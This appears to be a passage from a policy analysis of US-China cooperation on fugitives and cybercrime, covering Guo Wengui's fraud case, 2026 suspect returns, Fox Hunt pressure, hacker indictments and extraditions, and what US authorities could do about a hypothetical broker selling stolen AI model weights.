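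A New York jury convicted Guo in July 2024 on nine of 12 charges of fraud and related crimes. Caixin Global (2026) reports that more than 5,500 investors bought shares in his media company between April and June 2020 alone. Judge Analisa Torres sentenced him to 30 years in prison on 29 June 2026 and ordered him to forfeit $889 million, according to Michigan Public's *Chinese billionaire Guo Wengui gets 30 years in U.S. prison* (2026). He plans to appeal.

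Xinhua's complaint about this "bitter lesson" has some merit, because the fraud ran from 2018 to 2023 and he could hardly have committed it from a Chinese prison. American prosecutors themselves complained that he had exploited lax asylum laws. But the fraud had not started when officials considered China's request in 2017. They had to consider whether the Chinese charges were sound and what would happen to him in China. His lawyers later pointed to a probation officer's letter describing scars and disfigurement from torture there.

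The conviction also doesn't show whether Guo committed the crimes alleged in China, since the jury heard a different case. Critics of Fox Hunt can't easily present him as a model dissident either. Torres said he had "preyed on those seeking to bring Democracy to China", so many of his victims were opponents of the Communist Party. He appears to have been both a political enemy of Beijing and a swindler, and the United States could prosecute him for fraud without sending him back. If his sentence stands, he will probably be about 80 before the United States can consider removing him.

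### The returns of July 2026

The two governments have had more success with suspects in violent crimes. In 2026, American authorities handed two suspects to China, and China handed over one American, according to Ministry of Public Security figures reported by Xinhua.

Of the two sent to China, one was wanted for smuggling and trafficking drugs. The ministry's summary doesn't include that person's name or the legal route used. The other was a man surnamed Liu, whom Chinese police accuse of leading the kidnapping and murder of a Chinese citizen lured to the Philippines in June 2024. He fled to the United States, where American officers arrested him in October 2024 using Chinese leads and evidence. They returned him on 20 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Key suspect in overseas kidnapping, murder of Chinese national repatriated from U.S* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report said he was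 flown to Beijing, and used a word that means sending someone back rather than extradition. Because the two countries have no extradition treaty, he was most likely removed under immigration law, though neither government appears to have published the order.

The American was Dan Hiers, a former police officer from South Carolina accused of sexually abusing a child and of shooting his wife in 2005. Chinese police handed him to American officers at Shanghai's Pudong airport on 23 July, according to Xinhua's *China repatriates U.S. fugitive wanted for serious violent crimes* (2026). CBS News' headline, *Ex-South Carolina police officer wanted for wife's murder extradited from China* (2026), calls this an extradition, but the U.S. Marshals Service's *‘15 Most Wanted’ Fugitive Hiers Back in U.S. to Face Justice* calls it a "coordinated removal". China most likely deported him as a foreigner with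 no right to stay.

The dates suggest a trade. Liu's return came three days before Hiers's, and Patel met Wang in Beijing the day after that, with a presidential summit two months away. *Former Charleston Cop's 21-Year Flight From Justice Ends* (Wood, 2026) reports that a woman in China recognised Hiers from a wanted notice in September 2018, when he was teaching English in Shanghai as "David Williams". Local media reported at the time that he was in Chinese custody, and nobody has explained the delay of nearly eight years before his return. He may have served a Chinese sentence, or China may have seen no advantage in sending him back sooner.

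Other facts suggest that each government would have acted anyway. The Americans arrested Liu 19 months before the presidents reached the "consensus" that the Chinese ministry credits for his return. Nor is 21 months unusually long for a contested removal. Both countries had good reasons to get rid of a foreigner accused of murder. China has sent wanted Americans home before without an obvious exchange. In May 2008 it deported Brian Woodring, a convicted child molester, and police arrested him when he landed in Chicago, according to the U.S. Marshals Service's *International Fugitive Arrested After Being Deported from China* (2008).

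I can't guess reliably without knowing when Liu's removal order became final and when China finished whatever proceedings it had against Hiers. The governments have not published either date.

If Liu's order had been final for months, or Hiers had been free to leave for years, officials must have chosen the week. For now, it seems most likely that the two sides coordinated the timing of two cases they were both willing to close.

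The November 2024 releases were much more clearly a trade. China freed three Americans at about the same time as President Biden granted clemency to Chinese prisoners, including the convicted intelligence officer Xu Yanjun. A president can lawfully grant clemency without anyone else's consent, but that power doesn't extend to removing someone with a valid claim to stay in the United States.

### Covert pressure

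When legal routes were too slow, some people working for China approached suspects directly. The first American trial over Fox Hunt concerned Xu Jin, a former official from Wuhan who lived in New Jersey with his family. Prosecutors said that the campaign's organisers flew Xu's elderly father in from China to persuade him to return, and that two men later left a note at the family's door. The note said his wife and children would be safe if he went back and spent ten years in prison.

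Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant working as a private investigator, helped find the family. In June 2023 a jury convicted him of acting as an illegal foreign agent and of interstate stalking, but acquitted him of conspiring to act as a foreign agent (Tracy, *Trump pardons ex-NYPD cop convicted of acting as agent of China*). The jury also convicted two other men. McMahon received 18 months in prison for his part in what the judge called "a campaign of transnational repression" (Peltz and Superville, *Former NYPD cop imprisoned for helping China stalk an expat*).

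Trump pardoned McMahon in November 2025. McMahon had always said he thought his client was a Chinese construction company. The Republic's *Trump pardons ex-NYPD officer who was convicted of helping China* reports that a White House official cited this explanation and his police commendations. Jaramillo and Waldenberg's *Trump approves pardon for former NYPD officer convicted in Chinese government scheme* reports that the White House also mentioned "issues" with the trial. Patel went to Beijing the same month, but nothing public connects his visit with the pardon. The offence is still a crime, and other private investigators who take such jobs can't count on a pardon.

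Xu's case also shows why the two governments end up arguing about different things. Tracy calls him a dissident, whereas China's Supreme People's Court lists him among the 100 most wanted corruption suspects and says courts have used special procedures for absent defendants against him. Both descriptions could be true, because an official can take bribes and also fall out with the party. China can fairly complain that a person with stolen money can live comfortably in America for decades. But threatening a suspect's family gives American judges another reason to believe the suspect would be unsafe in China, so the covert campaign has probably made lawful returns harder.

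### The price of a model thief

What China might ask for depends on the broker's nationality. If the broker were a foreigner living in China, Chinese police could deport the broker, as they did Hiers. If the broker were Chinese, the FBI could hope only for an arrest, evidence and the seizure of the files, and China might still want a suspect in return.

A hacker would be the most natural person for the United States to hand over in exchange. In August 2026, China News Service profiled a Chinese cyber police officer who had pursued a Red Notice fugitive abroad in a hacking case and brought the suspect home. If a similar suspect were in the United States on an expired visa, American officials would have clear legal grounds for an arrest. China might prefer a critic of the party, or one of the 36 people on its list of 100 fugitives who are still at large.

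| Possible Chinese request | Could US officials lawfully agree? |
|---|---|
| Remove a Chinese citizen who has a final removal order | Yes, unless a court has stopped the removal |
| Arrest a suspect who has no right to stay | Yes, but they can't promise that the suspect will lose in court |
| Arrest a suspect on a Red Notice alone | No |
| Return a person with asylum or protection from torture | No, unless that protection first ends through legal proceedings |
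| Return an American citizen | No, because there is no extradition treaty |
| Prosecute a suspect in the United States with Chinese evidence | Yes, if the conduct broke American law |
| Return stolen money | Yes, if an American court approves |
| Let Chinese officers interview a suspect | Yes, if the Justice Department agrees and the suspect is willing |
| Pardon someone convicted of working for China | Yes, but only the president can do it |

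The requests in the table that need no court could be met within the broker's seven days, but most of the others could not. Liu's return took 21 months from his arrest, even though he was accused of murder and China supplied the evidence. The FBI could offer to arrest a suspect in that time, but not to return him to China. Chinese police would have to raid the broker's flat first, then wait perhaps two years to find out whether the Americans had kept their side of the bargain. Beijing might well keep the broker's customer records in the meantime.

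Help recovering money may be a better offer than the return of fugitives. American courts can enforce a foreign confiscation order if the owner had a fair chance to contest it, and no one has to be sent to China. China also wants the money, and its Sky Net campaign recovered 23.66 billion yuan ($3.39 billion) in the first 11 months of 2025. A promise to pursue a particular account would be easier to keep than a promise to return a person, though the account's owner could still fight confiscation in court for years.

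American officials could also prepare by agreeing with China in advance on which fugitives they can realistically return, as the 2017 clause proposed. They could not delay those returns until a laboratory's model was stolen, because the law requires the government to remove someone within 90 days of a final order, and courts will generally not let it detain anyone for much more than six months unless removal is likely soon. China, by contrast, seems to have had Hiers for nearly eight years before it sent him home.

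## What US indictments achieve without Chinese help

If Beijing asks too much, or its police don't answer, American prosecutors can still charge the broker. They have charged Chinese hackers since 2014, although most of the suspects live in China, where American officers can't arrest them. The charges, and the seizures and sanctions that often come with them, have disrupted some hacking and led to a few arrests in other countries. But hardly anyone has gone to prison, and the arrests have taken far longer than the broker's seven days.

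### Charges since 2014

In May 2014 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted five Chinese army officers for breaking into the networks of a trade union and five companies, including makers of steel, solar panels and nuclear power equipment. The United States had never charged a foreign state's employees with this kind of hacking. Beijing was unlikely to surrender soldiers who may well have been following orders, and none of the five has appeared in an American court.

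Prosecutors later charged people who hacked for money. In September 2020 they announced cases against five Chinese hackers and two Malaysian businessmen over a campaign that security researchers call APT41. According to the Justice Department's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*, the hackers attacked more than 100 companies and other organisations, stole source code and used ransomware. Two of them worked with the businessmen to profit from break-ins at video game companies. One hacker allegedly boasted of ties to the Ministry of State Security, but the indictments did not identify a strong official link, according to The Standard's *Sichuan hackers linked to spying on HK activists*.

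In March 2025 prosecutors charged 12 more people. Eight worked for i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for hire, and two were alleged members of the hacking group APT27. The other two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which the FBI would have to ask for help finding the broker. A leak of i-Soon's documents had exposed much of its business a year earlier, according to Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025). Prosecutors alleged that the company charged Chinese security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each e-mail inbox it broke into. The US Treasury described one of the APT27 defendants, Zhou Shuai, as a data broker, so he is probably the closest real counterpart to the imagined broker.

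The table covers these cases and three others.

| Case | People charged | Alleged link to the Chinese state | Arrested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army officers, 2014 | 5 | Serving officers | 0 | No trial |
| Xu Yanjun, 2018 | 1 | Intelligence officer | 1, in Belgium | 20-year sentence, then clemency in 2024 |
| APT41, 2020 | 7 | One boasted of connections | 2, in Malaysia | Extradition still in dispute in 2024 |
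| Wang Yunhe, 2023 | 1 | None | 1, in Singapore | Has fought extradition since 2024 |
| i-Soon and APT27, 2025 | 12 | Two police officers and their contractors | 0 | All at large when prosecutors announced the charges |
| Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, 2025 | 2 | Contractors for state security | 1, in Italy | Xu pleaded not guilty; Zhang is at large |

Police have arrested five of these 28 people, all outside China, and only two have reached an American court. The arrest rate among all Chinese hackers charged since 2014 may well be lower, because several cases in the table became well known through an arrest.

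### Arrests in third countries

The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries. If a suspect visits one of them, American officials can ask the local police for a provisional arrest and send the full extradition papers later. A local court then decides whether the request meets the treaty's conditions, and a minister usually makes the final decision.

Arresting suspects abroad works best when they don't know about the charges. The Justice Department filed a warrant for Xu Zewei in November 2023, according to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*, but prosecutors did not unseal his indictment until after his arrest. Italian police detained him in Milan in July 2025 as he got off a plane from China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. He had come on holiday with his wife. If prosecutors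 had published his name in 2023, he would probably have gone somewhere else.

Xu is accused of stealing COVID-19 research from American universities and of taking part in Hafnium, a campaign against Microsoft's e-mail servers that the FBI says compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. An Italian court ruled in April 2026 that he could be extradited, and Giorgia Meloni's government then decided to send him, according to Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026). He reached Texas nearly ten months after his arrest. Fadda (2026), in *Taglia da 10 milioni su Zhang Yu*, reports that he pleaded not guilty and says he has been mistaken for another person with the same name.

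Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to get designs for an engine fan from GE Aviation. In 2018 he travelled to Belgium to meet a GE engineer, who was by then cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested him. He became the first Chinese spy extradited to the United States, and a jury convicted him in 2021, according to Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024). Xu had spent less than seven years in custody when President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 in a prisoner exchange with China (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*, 2024).

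The two Malaysians in the APT41 case, Wong Ong Hua and Ling Yang Ching, could be arrested at home because Malaysia has an extradition treaty with the United States. Malaysian police arrested them in September 2020. In January 2023 a judge in their case struck down two sections of Malaysia's extradition law (Free Malaysia Today, *Extradition Act provisions violate judicial power, says judge*, 2023). An appeal court restored both sections in July 2024 (Free Malaysia Today, *Home ministry wins appeal to reinstate provisions under extradition law*, 2024), and the extradition case was due back in a lower court that August. By then, nearly four years had passed since the arrests without a decision to surrender the men, even though both countries wanted the case to proceed. No later outcome appears to be public.

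Wang Yunhe's case is the best guide to what might happen if the broker left China, since he is Chinese and prosecutors allege only a profit motive. They say he infected millions of home computers and sold other criminals the use of those computers' internet connections. He was indicted in Texas in May 2023, and Singapore's police arrested him a year later and seized 50 of his belongings, according to Singapore Law Watch. He has objected to extradition ever since. In August 2026, more than two years after his arrest, Singapore's highest court rejected his separate complaint about the seizure (Lum, 2026, *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings*).

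Other governments do extradite suspects to the United States. In October 2026 the Netherlands extradited Zheng Zhao, a Chinese citizen accused of taking part in a cryptocurrency scam run from Cambodia, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026). Montenegro recently extradited an alleged Iranian state hacker, which Arghire (2026) describes as unusual in *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US*. A private criminal should be easier to extradite than a state hacker, because the arresting government has less reason to fear a diplomatic dispute.

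### Servers, money, sanctions and rewards

Investigators can seize the equipment a hacker uses without catching the hacker, as long as the equipment is in a country that will help or belongs to a company that obeys American courts. In the APT41 case, the FBI used warrants to take over hundreds of accounts, servers and web addresses. Several technology companies closed other accounts at the same time, and Microsoft blocked the hackers' access to victims' computers.

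In August 2026 the FBI seized the web addresses of two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Justice Department (2026) attributes the platforms to QTFY, a group employed by a company in Nanjing, and Patel said Chinese hackers had used them to hide the origin of their attacks. *US seizes Chinese hacking platforms targeting Nasa, Fed and Senate* (The Star, 2026) reports that the group had worked for China's security ministry and military. According to the FBI affidavit described in *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More* (de Guzman, 2026), the group's operations went back to 2018, about eight years before the seizure.

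Such losses can be temporary. The FBI seized BreachForums, a market for stolen data, in May 2024, and its operators had it running again within about two weeks. An outage of that length would still hinder a broker who needed a particular forum to reach customers, but not one who could send them the files directly.

Seizing cryptocurrency can be easier than arresting a suspect. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers about 75 bitcoins, and the FBI recovered roughly 64 of them a month later. Agents could trace the payment on Bitcoin's public ledger, but to seize the money they also needed the private key, the secret number that controls a bitcoin address. A court can order an exchange that holds the key to freeze the funds, but if the broker keeps the key on a laptop in China, the FBI usually can't seize the money even though it can trace it.

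A large seizure can also start a dispute. After American prosecutors moved to confiscate the Prince Group's $15 billion in bitcoin, a Chinese government cybersecurity centre suggested that American state hackers had originally stolen the coins.

The Treasury can impose sanctions without an arrest or even a criminal charge. An executive order of April 2015 allows it to freeze the American assets of people who carry out serious cyberattacks, and of companies that knowingly use trade secrets stolen that way. American banks and businesses must then stop dealing with them. This may not trouble a criminal who lives on cryptocurrency in China, but it could ruin a Chinese AI company with foreign customers, so sanctions would probably deter the broker's buyers more than the broker.

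The State Department also offers rewards, such as the $10 million it offered in October 2026 for information on the whereabouts of Zhang Yu, Xu Zewei's co-defendant (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*). That programme covers hackers who work for foreign governments, but the department has another for organised crime. A reward could easily exceed what a broker's partner would earn from selling the model. But anyone in China who took American government money for information would risk prosecution for espionage, so the best informants might be customers or accomplices outside China.

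### Whether charges deter hackers

The evidence that charges deter anyone is weak. FireEye recorded a fall in Chinese hacking that began soon after the first indictment, but Xi was reorganising the army's hacking units around the same time. No study appears to have separated the two effects.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Between May 2021 and February 2022, after prosecutors had charged five alleged members of APT41, the group broke into the networks of at least six American state governments, according to the security company Mandiant. Those five may not have been involved, since researchers use "APT41" as a label for certain tools and techniques, but the charges evidently did not deter everyone who used them. In 2018, the American legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams had argued that US indictments had failed because Chinese theft continued.

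Some Justice Department officials have come close to conceding that indictments alone do little to deter hackers in China. When the department announced the APT41 charges, Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen accused the Chinese Communist Party of "making China safe for cybercriminals so long as they attack computers outside China". A hacker who believes this has little to fear from an American indictment except losing the ability to travel abroad.

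Prosecutors have two arguments for bringing charges without Chinese help. First, a suspect who travels abroad can still be arrested years later. Xu Zewei was arrested on holiday more than four years after the last intrusion in his indictment, and Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division said afterwards that other contractors "face the same risk". Second, charges have purposes besides punishment. Announcing the i-Soon charges, Sue Bai of the Justice Department said they were "exposing" the officials behind the attacks, according to TechRepublic's *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network*. Companies can also learn from public charges whom to guard against, and on the day of the APT41 announcement the FBI gave them technical details they could use to look for the hackers in their own networks.

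Both replies are reasonable, but they defend the indictments as a measure that works slowly. A broker motivated by money should also be easier to deter than an army officer, because the broker wants to spend the proceeds, possibly abroad, while the officer gets promoted for obeying orders. That helps only if the broker thinks about arrest before the theft. Once the files are on sale, the broker might respond to the threat of prosecution by selling them faster.

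US charges against Chinese army officers may also have encouraged China to use contractors, who make its role harder to prove, though China had other reasons to use them and might have done so anyway. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, contractors break into computers widely, sell the Chinese government the information it wants, and sell the rest to other buyers. A contractor could therefore steal a model's weights for an intelligence service and sell a second copy to a broker.

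### Exposed sources and careless claims

The other side can learn from an indictment what investigators know. Prosecutors allege that Xu Zewei told a Shanghai security officer on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a university's network, and that three days later the officer told him which mailboxes to search. Anyone in Shanghai who reads the indictment can guess that the Americans obtained the two men's messages, and can avoid communicating the same way. Prosecutors can respond that they choose what to publish, and that these messages were five years old by 2025. But in a theft of weights, the useful messages would be only days old, and the FBI could lose its best source of information about the broker by publishing them.

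Mistakes in announcements do harm too. The Justice Department first listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among QTFY's victims. Two days later it changed "victims" to "targets" because the affidavit did not support the original claim, according to *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026). The case was still serious, since investigators had confirmed some intrusions, including several at national laboratories. But the mistake gave Chinese officials a good example to cite if they wanted to dismiss the next accusation. If the department announced that a thief had taken a whole model and then found that only part of it had been taken, Beijing could cite the error as a reason to refuse any help.

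### China's retaliation and counter-accusations

After the first indictment, China suspended the cyber working group, called the charges fabricated and summoned the American ambassador. The two governments did not agree on another regular dialogue about cybercrime for more than a year. During that time, anyone who wanted Chinese help with a hacker would have had fewer people to ask, and the five indicted officers were no closer to a trial.

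Countries that make arrests for the United States can face more serious consequences. In 2014 Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who later admitted helping hackers steal American military aircraft designs. A few weeks later, China detained a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border. In December 2018 it detained two more Canadians, days after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei. It released them the day she was allowed to go home. When Italy extradited Xu Zewei, China's foreign ministry publicly criticised the decision. A smaller country that depended on Chinese trade might well let the broker leave for home without making an arrest.

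China has also copied the American method. In April 2025, six weeks after the i-Soon charges, police in Harbin accused three people they called NSA agents of attacking the computers of the Asian Winter Games, put them on a wanted list and offered rewards for information. That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. Neither accusation led to an arrest, and China could hardly have expected one, so its officials seem to value the publicity, as American prosecutors do.

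Recent charges have done less damage to police cooperation than the first ones did. Patel visited a ministry in Beijing eight months after prosecutors had charged two of its officers. The FBI's San Diego office investigated the scam centres in Dubai that Chinese police helped to close in April 2026, and four months later the same office took part in the QTFY seizures. The presidents still held their summit in September.

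That record suggests the FBI could charge the broker without losing Chinese help against fraud. It is weaker evidence about help with hacking, which neither side has listed as a subject for the working groups. The charges may be one reason for that omission, because a Chinese police officer who discussed hacking cases with the FBI would be talking to an agency that has helped charge his colleagues with hacking.

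Arrests can give the United States something to bargain with. China valued Xu Yanjun enough to include him in the November 2024 prisoner exchange. According to Fortune (2024), China said the United States had also returned a suspect wanted by Beijing for crimes. A hacker in an American prison might therefore be more useful to the FBI in a deal for stolen weights than as a deterrent to others. But such deals also reward governments for detaining foreigners. Charges against people who remain in China give the United States much less leverage, because it has no prisoner to return.

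### What the United States could do about the broker

On the first day, American agents could contact the broker and pose as buyers. They could ask for a sample to check that the files were real, learn where the broker wanted the money sent and perhaps negotiate past the seventh day. If the broker asked for about as much as TeamPCP did for Mistral's code, the government could afford to pay. But it could not rely on a promise to sell to only one buyer, since the broker could keep a copy and sell it again.

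The laboratory could also give hosting companies the hash of the stolen files so they could search their servers for exact copies. If a host in the third country found one, the local police could preserve the disk and take the server offline, possibly within the week. The FBI would have to weigh this against the chance that the broker would notice and publish the model early. Seizing the server makes most sense if the buyer has the only copy outside China, but investigators are unlikely to know whether that is the case.

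| Target | American action without China | Possible in seven days? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves in a friendly country | Local police arrest them | Only if investigators already know who they are | Copies they have sent |
| The advertisement | The FBI seizes the website or asks its host to remove the page | Yes | The broker can advertise elsewhere |
| The payments | An exchange freezes the money | Yes, if it passes through an exchange that cooperates | Money the broker holds directly |
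| The hosted copy | Police in the third country seize the server | Possibly | Copies made from it |
| A company that bought the model | Sanctions or prosecution | No | The company may keep using the model |
| The broker | Prosecutors file secret charges and wait for a trip abroad | Very unlikely | The broker's own copies and customer list |

A company, particularly one that does business in the United States, can be easier to try than a hacker. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei plans to appeal. The verdict came almost eight years after Meng's arrest, and by then the company had become one of China's main makers of AI chips. Prosecutors might eventually win a similar case against a company that bought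 stolen weights, but the model would be long out of date by the time they did.

Most of these steps limit the number of copies or the profit, but none of them removes the files from the broker's computer. American intelligence agencies might be able to break into that computer and delete them, but Beijing already accuses them of this kind of intrusion, and they could not be sure that the broker had no copy on another disk. Only Chinese police can search the flat, seize every device in it and question the broker about who has bought a copy.

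The FBI would have to decide early whether to ask Chinese police for help. Secret charges work only while the broker feels safe enough to travel, and a request would reveal the FBI's interest. The police might then warn the broker or stop the broker from leaving China, and either would end the chance of an arrest somewhere like Milan. If the model could do serious harm, that chance is probably worth giving up, because Xu Zewei was arrested about 20 months after the warrant and the broker would publish the weights in seven days.
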